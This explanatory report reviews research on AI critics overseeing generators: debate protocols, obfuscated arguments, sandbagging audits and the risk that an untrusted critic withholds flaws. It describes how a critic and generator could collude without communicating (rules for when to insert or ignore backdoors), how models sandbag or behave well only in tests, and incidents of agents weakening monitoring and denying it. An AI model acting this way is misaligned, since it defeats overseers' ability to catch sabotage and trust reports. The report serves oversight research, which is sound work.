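For comparison, the team trained another generator only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The helpful generator solved substantially more problems than the original model, and its solutions were still as easy to judge as the original model's at the end of training. It solved fewer than the generator trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that is easy to check.

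The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky generators against it with several rewards. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the generator's pre-training compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until round four.

A larger verifier wasn't always better in the main training procedure. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the generator's compute, but a verifier as large as the generator didn't become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they may also have chosen poor training settings. If the resemblance is the cause, using the same model as both generator and verifier could weaken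 the competition between them.

The sneaky generator's early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had a single subtle flaw, such as one wrong step in turning the words of a problem into an equation. Contractors also became worse at spotting the flaws, although this comes from a pilot study that had problems in its design. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such generators to produce training material for critics.

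The procedure needs problems with known answers. Without them, the researchers couldn't have told whether a convincing solution deserved the helpful reward or the sneaky one. They hoped that clear reasoning would carry over to problems without known answers, but they didn't test this.

### Critics trained against generators that insert errors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained a critic that explains errors. They started with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy, the sneaky generator, turned a correct step in a mathematical solution into a wrong one. The other, the critic, read the solution up to that point and wrote a short critique with a verdict on the step. If the critic caught the error, it scored +1 and the generator scored −1. If it missed the error, the scores were reversed.

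To check that an altered step was wrong, the researchers had a third model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They kept the pair only if the original step led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never did. This avoids human labelling, but it leaves out errors that a solver can sometimes recover from.

On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the errors, the critic's average accuracy on correct and incorrect steps rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. The competition helped only when the generator and critic were fairly evenly matched. After the first round, the generator fooled the new critic just 13.2% of the time, and training on those contests lowered the critic's accuracy to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues reached 77.7% by pitting the improved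 generator against the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

A critic can win more of its games and still become worse at catching some kinds of flaw, which matters for oversight. On DeltaBench, a test built from longer chains of reasoning, average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5% after training, but the share of wrong steps that the critic caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The average rose because the critic accepted many more correct steps. The decline wasn't general, since the critic caught slightly more errors after training on a third test, PRM800K.

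When the generator writes programs, researchers can often check the critic's objections by running code. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic proposes an input that it expects to make the program fail, and a validator compares the program's output with that of a reference solution. *ATGen* (2025) trains a model to write tests, then challenges it with incorrect programs that pass those tests. Both results depend on correct reference material, so the critic gains nothing from a persuasive but false objection.

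Generators rewarded for inserting bugs may produce flaws of little practical interest. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found that a reward from unit tests alone can lead to unrealistic bugs, so it tied the generator to examples from reference sources. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the highest reward for bugs that another model can fix only rarely. Both projects train models to repair code, but critics have a similar problem. CriticGPT had already learned to overlook kinds of error that people seldom planted.

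These experiments show that opposed rewards can train a critic to find more flaws. But none of them gave the critic a reason of its own to protect the generator, so they don't show whether opposed rewards would overcome such a reason, as the incentive argument also requires.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

The main objection to debate is that a deceptive generator may be able to build an argument so long that neither it nor a better-informed critic knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem while testing debate with people arguing about physics questions, and in *Debate update* (2020) they call such arguments obfuscated.

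They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and splits this into two claims, that there are no prime factors below some number *X* and that there are none above it. The honest debater can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, so one of these claims must be false. But saying which one would reveal something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range, and almost every part that the judge checks will contain no factor.

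Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps, one of them false, and the critic can challenge only one. If it can't tell where the flaw is, it has a 0.1% chance of choosing correctly. The reward of 10 in the payoff example is then worth 0.01 on average, so even a critic that is certain the answer is wrong has almost no incentive to object to a particular step.

Leike's rule that the generator must bear the burden of proof doesn't solve this, because an honest generator may also need a long argument in which every step matters. The judge sees much the same thing in both cases. One side says the argument is probably sound, the other says it must contain a flaw somewhere, and the steps the judge checks look correct.

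Barnes and Christiano thought the RSA example itself would be manageable, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more concerned about the physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. To do this, they picked a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater had either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to support the wrong answer.

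Barnes and Christiano had already found remedies for other tricks. When a debater exploited an ambiguous word, for example, the opponent could question a saved copy of that debater, which didn't know how the argument had continued. Nothing similar worked for obfuscated arguments. They concluded that debate could be trusted only when an argument was small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

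### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), an earlier theoretical response, presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge, which loses much of the saving expected from debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the critic has to do. The generator, called the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. The generator then picks a subclaim, says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. This continues until a human judge can settle the last subclaim. The generator earns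 reward in each round only if it correctly predicts the direction of the critic's error, and the critic loses whatever the generator gains.

The critic therefore no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The critic gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the generator picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the generator obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. In code review, a critic could give parts of a program that look likely to contain bugs a low probability of being correct, and the generator would have to supply tests that raise that probability.

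Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the generator's expected reward over *d* rounds of subdivision:

- An honest generator with a suitable argument can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1).
- For any generator strategy, some critic can hold the average reward to at most P(the generator is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

Here η is a small allowance that shrinks as the critic uses more computation, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of flipping between true and false, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would be enough to threaten this conclusion, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

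Robust arguments also reduce the number of debates needed for training. If a critic picks one of ten subclaims at random in each of five rounds, it finds a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, the new protocol needs on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to produce a useful training signal.

A generator will lose if its only correct arguments are fragile, even if both models can identify its answer as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some true answers, because it can't distinguish fragile arguments from obfuscated ones and must reject both to remove the advantage of obfuscation. They suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where everything may depend on one step, and debate for claims supported by many independent pieces of evidence.

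The guarantee against dishonest generators holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so a particular wrong answer can still win. The bound on the critic's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the critic's computation is comparable to the generator's only when *q* is small. The proof shows that a suitable critic exists, but it doesn't give developers a way to build one because the construction needs access to the true answers. Ordinary training would have to find such a critic some other way. The theorem also needed a repair in July 2026, after three of its authors found an error in the original definition of stability.

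### A safety case that uses debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on these incentives. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

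1. Training has brought the models close to the best equilibrium strategies for debate.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

For the first claim, the developer needs evidence that the models aren't deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn high reward. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this. The second claim requires both a solution to obfuscated arguments and judges whose mistakes don't consistently favour wrong answers, because random mistakes should average out during training but systematic ones won't. Prover-estimator debate also doesn't include the questioning of saved copies that Barnes and Christiano used against ambiguous words, so a generator might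 still win by using one term in two senses.

Human judges are too slow to decide every debate, so the plan uses a model that imitates them. Buhl and colleagues recognise that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. They would support their case with evidence that the judge model isn't capable of such deception, but doubt this would work for sufficiently capable judges. Rewarding the generator and critic against each other offers little protection if the judge that assigns the rewards is part of the collusion.

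The fourth claim limits where developers could use the argument. In the sketch, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, which the developers reset after each run. The agent's final paper has to pass several separate debates before anyone uses it. Where one bad action could cause great harm, a low average error rate isn't enough. Honest answers may not be enough either, since *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that models can follow the rules honestly and still disclose information they shouldn't in what they say during the debate. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques, though they expect better techniques to strengthen it considerably.

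## The case that an untrusted critic's silence is no evidence

People usually want an AI critic because they don't fully trust the generator. Sceptics point out that the same company tends to train both, with similar methods and data and often from the same base model. If those methods can produce a generator that hides flaws, they can also produce a critic that doesn't report them.

Holden Karnofsky describes a hope that sceptics reject in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes. He compares people overseeing advanced AI to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child can't judge the candidates directly, but might get them to criticise one another and then only have to check basic facts. This works if a candidate who spots a fraud has a reason to mention it. If all the candidates would gain from the same fraud, the child will hear complaints only about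 smaller faults, and those complaints may all be true.

### A good record and the rare case

A critic can be helpful nearly all the time and still stay silent about the most dangerous flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it reviews 10,000 flawed programs, ten of which contain a backdoor that would give an AI system control of the company's servers. It flags 80% of the ordinary flaws and none of the backdoors. Its overall detection rate is then 79.92%, too close to 80% for any realistic test to detect the difference. Average helpfulness mostly measures how the critic handles ordinary flaws, which it has no reason to hide.

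Let *r* be the share of flaws that the critic reports when it is honest, and *w* the chance that it withholds the flaw in question. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, then

odds of a flaw after silence = odds before × [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)].

If *r* is 80% and *w* is zero, silence cuts the odds to a fifth of their earlier value. If *w* is 90% instead, the odds fall by only 8%. A more skilful critic would then barely help, because even one that finds every flaw could only lower the odds to *w* times their earlier value, a fall of 10%.

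The value of *w* also depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose developers see a 5% chance that their training methods produce models that sabotage work. Before looking at any code, they might put the chance that the critic withholds flaws at 5% too. But a deliberate backdoor would mean that the methods had gone wrong, and a critic trained with the same methods would then probably have gone wrong too. For that backdoor, *w* could be close to 100%. The critic's silence may therefore be good evidence against accidental bugs but almost no evidence against sabotage. It is no evidence at all only if *w* is exactly 100%, and how close *w* gets to that depends on how strongly the two models' failures are correlated.

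### What deliberate withholding requires

A critic deliberately withholds a flaw only if it

1. recognises the flaw,
2. prefers that the flaw pass, by more than it values any reward for reporting it, and
3. can tell the case from a test.

A critic that doesn't recognize a flaw misses it by honest error, and one that doesn't want the flaw to pass has no reason to stay silent about it. A critic that couldn't tell real cases from tests would have to either report everything or withhold planted flaws too and risk exposure. But it doesn't need to be certain. If exposure would be 99 times as bad for the critic as letting one flaw pass would be good, it should withhold whenever it is more than 99% sure that the case is real.

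A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gives a similar list for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the list includes strong goal-directedness, misalignment with the developers' intent, and situational awareness. The researchers trained models against covert behaviour, which included withholding information and deliberately underperforming. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of such behaviour fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed these remarks and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better when they suspected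 a test.

Most other safeguards also target the critic's preference. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes dedicated overseers with no stake in the reward pursued by the agents they watch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal oversight of AI agents, would allow rules requiring the overseer to run on a different model from the agent, to reduce the risk of collusion between copies.

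| Safeguard | Condition it targets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for exposing flaws | Preference | The critic values the flaw more than the reward |
| Training against covert behaviour | Preference | The critic learns to be open only in tests |
| Overseer with no stake in the generator's reward | Preference | It has another reason to let the flaw pass |
| Different underlying model | Preference | The two models have developed similar aims |
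| Planted flaws and sandbagging audits | Telling cases from tests | Real flaws look different from planted ones |
| Weaker critic that developers trust | Preference and telling cases from tests | The critic doesn't recognise the flaw |

Developers can't remove a critic's ability to recognise flaws, because the critic would then be useless. Untrusted monitoring, where one possibly misaligned model reviews another, has the same problem, and *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that it needs its own measures against collusion.

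### Why the models need not communicate

*When AI critique works even with misaligned models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which developers couldn't prevent collusion by keeping the generator and critic apart. The overseers can't tell by reading difficult code whether it contains a backdoor, but they can check an explanation of one. They therefore train a generator and a critic on simple tasks, using answers and backdoors that people wrote.

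A misaligned generator could follow the rule "add a backdoor whenever the task is obviously too difficult to be one of the training tasks", and a misaligned critic could follow the rule "report only backdoors that look man-made". Both models would behave perfectly during training, but on difficult tasks every backdoor would get through. Each model needs only the task or code it is given, so there would be no message to intercept or earlier agreement to discover. The critic could tell that it wasn't being tested, because people couldn't have written the backdoor. CriticGPT's neglect of errors that people rarely planted would look much the same from outside, though it wasn't deliberate.

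*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* outlines two more exotic ways for AI systems to coordinate. Systems that reason alike might each expect the other to make the same choice, or they might inspect each other's code to establish trust. The essay calls both plausible but unnecessary to its argument. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research that measured coordination in groups of language models with no explicit communication channel. In its own simulated markets, instructions that forbade collusion didn't reliably stop it. Those agents were setting output for profit, which gave them a much more direct incentive to collude than a critic has to protect a generator. The result is therefore mainly a reason not to rely on an instruction to be honest.

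The LessWrong essay is more hopeful about critics that can't follow their rule perfectly. Suppose a critic explains a real backdoor in 1% of its attempts. If the overseers sample 300 critiques, the chance that at least one explains it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. They then have to check every claim, and if a tenth of the critiques contain a convincing false alarm, they will have to sort about three true claims from about 30 false ones. Similar slips by the generator wouldn't help, because if 1% of its programs were clean, the overseers couldn't tell which ones.

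Such slips would come from a critic's imperfect control over its own output, not from uncertainty about whether it is being tested. Even an uncertain critic's best strategy is to stay silent whenever the risk is low enough. Current language models choose their words partly at random, which makes some slips likely. But a critic that can reread its drafts and discard the revealing ones has more control, so the essay suggests that overseers may need to see everything the model writes. Silence across hundreds of attempts is better evidence than a single silence, but how much better depends on how often a critic that is trying to withhold criticism would slip, which nobody knows.

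### A weaker critic that developers trust

Many who hold the worst-case view would use a less capable critic, such as an older or smaller model that they believe is too limited to plan sabotage or to tell real cases from tests. If they are right, this critic won't deliberately withhold flaws it finds, but it will miss more of them.

The formula above allows a rough comparison. When a trusted critic that finds 30% of hidden flaws stays silent, the odds of a flaw fall by 30%. A stronger, untrusted critic that would report 90% of them if it were honest gives better evidence by its silence as long as *w*, the chance that it withholds, is below two-thirds. Sceptics who expect *w* to be near 100% for sabotage should therefore prefer the trusted critic, even if it finds few flaws, while someone who puts *w* at 20% should prefer the untrusted one. Developers can also run both, since the trusted critic's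 reports don't become less reliable when an untrusted critic works beside it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight. From the win rates they gave every model two Elo ratings (the scoring system used in chess), one for each role. An overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability

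1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below an opponent therefore wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then related skill in each role to general ability, which they measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In their model, skill is flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once further ability brings no advantage.

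They used these lines to study a chain of successive overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each contest easier, but every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gives the best overall chance, with these results for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

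| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who chose at random would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks. The trend is encouraging, though, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, extra ability helped the attackers much more than the overseers.

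But the stronger attackers did better because they more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the overseer than those of weaker attackers. In the games actually played, even the strongest attackers didn't get much beyond a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The 10% estimate depends on extending the fitted lines and assuming that neither side's skill levels off.

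The estimates could also err in the other direction. Engels and colleagues simply told the opponents to deceive, and they acknowledge that the backdoors were often obvious to people. They also assumed that the two debaters wouldn't cooperate to mislead the judge and that the steps in the chain were independent. If one step fails unnoticed, a misaligned model becomes the next trusted overseer, and the contest that follows offers no protection.

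A weak critic can also do harm by giving bad advice. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studied language-model critics in automated searches for machine learning models and found that adding one sometimes made the results worse. The harm shrank as critics became more capable, but there was no general level of ability above which a critic was safe to add. The search could tolerate errors in random directions, but not errors that kept pushing it the same way. The paper recommends comparing every run that uses a critic with a run that has none.

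### When weak critics improve strong models

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) are more positive about weak critics. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, they argue that a critic can be useful without solving the problem or finding every error. It can suggest that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking, and leave the stronger model to work out the rest. In their experiments, a strong model answered a question, a model at most about a quarter of its size criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it.

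| Test | Strong model alone | After revision with a weak critic |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions, one attempt | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| The same, at least one of 16 attempts correct | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following detailed instructions, one attempt | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| The same, at least one of 16 attempts correct | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics, one attempt | 71.7% | 75.0% |

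The critic could solve only 40% of the mathematics problems by itself, yet the strong model still improved, though the gain amounts to only two more correct answers out of 60. Part of the improvement may come from the strong model working on each answer twice, because Jin and colleagues didn't compare this with letting it revise without a critique. In the instruction test, they tried reusing critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. The strong model still reached 88.0% over 16 attempts, compared with 77.8% without revision. On the science questions, the same kind of critique eliminated the benefit.

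The team then trained strong models to give the improved answers without help. They kept a critique only if it seemed relevant and the revised answer was correct. At the best point in training, average accuracy had risen from 61.6% to 68.7% on instructions and from 38.2% to 42.7% on science questions.

These results assume a strong model that tries to improve. The critic only offers a hint, and the strong model decides how to use it. An honest model that overlooked a boundary case will fix it. A deceptive model could fix the fault the critic mentioned, keep the backdoor, and learn something about what the critic notices. The correctness check would catch some of this, but it needs tasks with known answers, where developers need a critic less. Jin and colleagues' method looks promising for models that make honest mistakes, but it offers little reassurance about sabotage, because nothing in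 the experiments gave the strong model a reason to keep its errors.

### How much reassurance present models give

Optimists reply that sceptics are describing models unlike the ones people use. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in simulated scenarios that included sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, none appeared seriously misaligned, though some cooperated with misuse and several flattered users. To withhold flaws together, a critic and generator would need compatible hidden aims and would have to act on them without making mistakes. If current models did this often, researchers would probably have caught some of them.

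Sceptics answer that such findings are weaker evidence if they come from tests a model can recognise, or from a reviewer that might itself be withholding criticism. Investigators faced the second problem in 2026, after OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no case in which it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have detected one.

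They did notice that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading, which may have made its summaries too charitable. That could be an ordinary weakness in its judgement, but it would still lead a critic to excuse the generator, and a reader of the summaries would have trouble telling whether the critic was protecting the generator deliberately.

The incident also gives optimists some support. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents discussed altering their own records, their stated aim was always to fool an automated scorer, never people. But the technology newsletter Platformer reports that the investigators' search found only three to six examples of agents briefly considering whether to alert a human. Nobody had asked these agents to act as critics, so their behaviour doesn't predict what they would write in a review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says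 its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports on cases closer to oversight, in which two agents weakened the system in October 2026 and one of them wrongly denied it. At the time of the report, OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

None of these cases shows a critic deliberately withholding a flaw to protect a generator. The sceptics' answer can't show that either, since it only gives a reason to discount good behaviour. Evidence that doesn't depend on the critic's word is more useful to both sides. If a company ran critic-approved code for a year and nothing serious went wrong, that would be evidence against frequent sabotage, though the code could still contain a backdoor meant for later use.

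## Whether a critic can be made to report every flaw it knows

A critic may recognise a flaw but not report it because it can't explain what is wrong. Researchers need to know how often to expect this before they look for flaws that a critic withholds deliberately.

### The discrimination-critique gap

Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model: generating an answer, discriminating (judging whether an answer contains a flaw) and critiquing (stating the flaw). A percentage of correct verdicts and a count of helpful critiques don't share a scale, so the researchers used each ability to pick an answer and measured how good the picked answers were:

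- For generating, they took a single answer from the model.
- For discriminating, they took two answers and kept the one that the model thought less likely to contain a flaw.
- For critiquing, they took two answers, had the model criticise each, and asked a person how valid and severe the criticisms were. They kept the answer with the less serious criticism.

One measure is how often the picked answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, counting a tie as half a win. Generating an ordinary answer scores 50% by definition. A perfect judge choosing between two answers would score 75% against an answer drawn at random from the same pair, because half the time the two are the same answer and otherwise the better one wins (½ × ½ + ½ × 1). The discrimination-critique gap is the discriminating score minus the critiquing score. If a hypothetical model scored 65% at discriminating and 58%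 at critiquing, the gap would be 7 points, and its verdicts would contain information about quality that its criticisms left out.

The gap was positive for summaries and logical formulas, but negative for addition and questions about a text. It can be negative because a person checks every criticism, so the critic can guess and rely on the person to reject wrong guesses. A model giving a yes-or-no verdict gets no such help. As models grew more capable, the gap held steady on summaries, may have fallen on most of the artificial tasks, and rose on the questions about a text. Saunders and colleagues concluded that critiquing showed no clear trend of catching up with discriminating.

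Writing more critiques helped only partly. When a person saw eight criticisms of each answer instead of one, they picked better answers but still seemed to do worse than the discriminator. In another test, where the model had to tell honest summaries from ones that people had written to mislead, its direct verdicts were more accurate than verdicts based on its most promising critique, however many critiques it wrote. This is awkward for oversight because a judge most needs someone to spell out the flaw when the work is misleading.

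Some of the information a discriminator uses may be impossible to express as criticism. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be poor. It would then be right to doubt the summary without having found anything wrong with it. A critic can also find flaws that a discriminator misses. If nobody has discovered a certain kind of security hole, people will label code that contains it as safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels will do the same. A critic might still describe the hole if it has learned to predict which criticisms people could confirm.

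### Why the gap can't distinguish inability from unwillingness

Nothing in their training gave these 2022 models a reason to withhold criticism, so inability presumably explains most of their gap. The gap is much harder to interpret in a critic that might have such a reason. Suppose that three critics each recognise the flaws in 80 out of 100 flawed programs:

| Critic | Programs it calls flawed when asked | Programs whose flaw it states | Gap |
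|---|---|---|---|
| Can't explain some of the flaws | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Withholds flaws only when writing critiques | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Withholds flaws in both cases | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The first two critics look identical, but one needs better training in explanation and the other is hiding something. The third looks best because it gives the same false answer twice. A critic that withholds flaws can also lower the discriminating score, because that score comes from the model's own verdicts. A developer who treats a small gap as a sign of honesty, or trains the critic to reduce it, could therefore favour the critic that lies consistently.

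Psychologists have a test for people who may be faking an impairment, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to language models. On a forced choice, someone who can't tell the answers apart will be right about as often as chance predicts, so someone who does significantly worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them. A tester could show a critic 100 pairs of programs, with one flawed program in each pair, and ask it to pick the flawed one. A critic that was guessing would have only about a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer right. But the test only catches a model that scores well below chance. When the researchers told small models to do badly, the models started to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

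*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below a model's true ability, which testers may not know. Its experiment therefore measures willingness to sandbag. The tester gives a model harmless data-analysis questions and tells it that a high score will lead to the removal of some of its capabilities. A model that deliberately does badly in response is willing to sandbag, though this doesn't show that it did so on any other test.

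### Testing a critic with planted flaws

Planted flaws let testers check what a critic reports without relying on its own account of what it knows. If the critic misses each planted flaw with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that it misses none out of *n* is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If the miss rate *q* is about 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 planted flaws is 5%. Testers who see no misses in 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For *n* planted flaws with no misses, this limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 planted flaws.

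This only holds for flaws that the critic can't tell from real ones. Suppose the critic recognizes 270 of the 300 as planted and reports them for that reason. Only the other 30 are evidence of how it treats real flaws, and reporting all 30 is compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%. The testers don't know which flaws the critic fails to recognize as planted, or whether there are any. CriticGPT did better on the kinds of bug that people insert, which suggests that planted flaws are hard to make realistic even when the critic isn't trying to spot them.

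A perfect record also requires flaws that the critic never overlooks, and those will tend to be easy ones. An honest critic that finds 80% of harder flaws will miss about 60 of 300. An equally skilled critic that withholds 5% of what it finds will leave about 72 unreported. Chance alone would typically move the honest critic's total by about 7 from one test to the next, so testers could barely tell the two critics apart even if they knew the honest rate exactly. Planted flaws work well against a critic that withholds often and indiscriminately, but much less well against one that withholds rarely or only for certain kinds of flaw.

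### A blinded search for models that held back

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran the most thorough published contest between people who build sandbagging models and people who try to detect them (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). The contest covered capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs a task. It didn't include a critic, so the results apply to critics only by analogy.

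One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were benign, though two of those had odd but harmless habits. A second team, which didn't know which models were which, spent up to 160 person-hours looking for the sandbaggers and could compare each model with a weaker one known to be benign. In a second phase, this team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability the second team put on each model being a sandbagger.

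| Model | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Benign, first model | 92% | 92% |
| Benign, second model | 91% | 49% |
| Benign, third model | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended deploying only the model that sandbagged on many tests. The team's real beliefs were probably less extreme than its answers, since it could win only by giving every sandbagger a probability of at least 90% of being one.

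Taylor and colleagues studied ten detection methods, including some they tried only after the game, when they knew the answers. Methods that relied on the models' outputs did worst. The team found nothing suspicious in what the broad sandbagger wrote, but plenty in the benign models' work. An AI tool for analysing transcripts flagged one benign model's score of 49.9% as a possible attempt to look unremarkable. Another benign model was a copy of the team's own trusted reference model, altered only to seem larger. Because the team expected a larger model to be more capable, they took this model's ordinary failures as evidence of sandbagging. Varying the prompts to bring out hidden ability also misled the team, because benign models often improved as much as sandbagging ones.

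Probes of the models' internal activations did better. Those trained to detect deception gave high readings on the broad sandbagger across many tests. But they also responded to a benign model's harmless habits and didn't work on the narrow sandbagger. The team didn't rely on them. After the game, the researchers tried probes trained specifically on sandbagging, with similar results. They also added random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt deliberate underperformance. The best score under noise averaged 1.09 times the original where models were sandbagging and 1.04 times where they weren't, too small a difference to be useful.

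Further training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct worked example restored both sandbagging models to full performance on the test the example came from. This exposed the broad sandbagger during the game. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking test, where it later raised the narrow sandbagger's score by about 35 percentage points. But one benign model also gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the team kept treating that model as a sandbagger. Examples from one test often improved the broad sandbagger's performance on others, but they did almost nothing for the narrow one. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests revealed no hidden ability in either sandbagger.

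Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. If the same is true of critics, developers could train a critic to report more flaws without first finding out whether it was withholding any. False positives would probably be a problem for critics too, since an honest critic might also find more flaws after further training and be mistaken for one that had withheld them. A critic that withholds only one kind of flaw would resemble the narrow sandbagger, which the team found hardest to expose.

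Critics are also probably harder cases than the models in the game. The game used tests with known answers, whereas nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. The researchers had trained the sandbagging models to underperform, which may make them easier to correct than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. On the other hand, a model that had to reason about when to hold back might reveal in its reasoning that it was doing so. The game included too few models, and only one team of investigators, to provide a general detection rate.

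### Eliciting good critiques by training

Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has. In 2024, researchers tested it on password-locked models, which, like the sandbaggers in the game, perform well only when the prompt contains a password. A few good demonstrations were enough to bring back the hidden ability without the password, and reinforcement learning largely succeeded too.

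To use demonstrations to train a critic to report the flaws it knows, developers need examples of critiques that point out real flaws. They can take these from planted flaws, bugs found after release, or a weaker critic that they trust. None of these sources covers flaws that only the strong critic can recognise, so developers would have to hope that training on known flaws carries over to unknown ones. This seems reasonable for a critic that habitually understates flaws, but less so for one that withholds criticism selectively.

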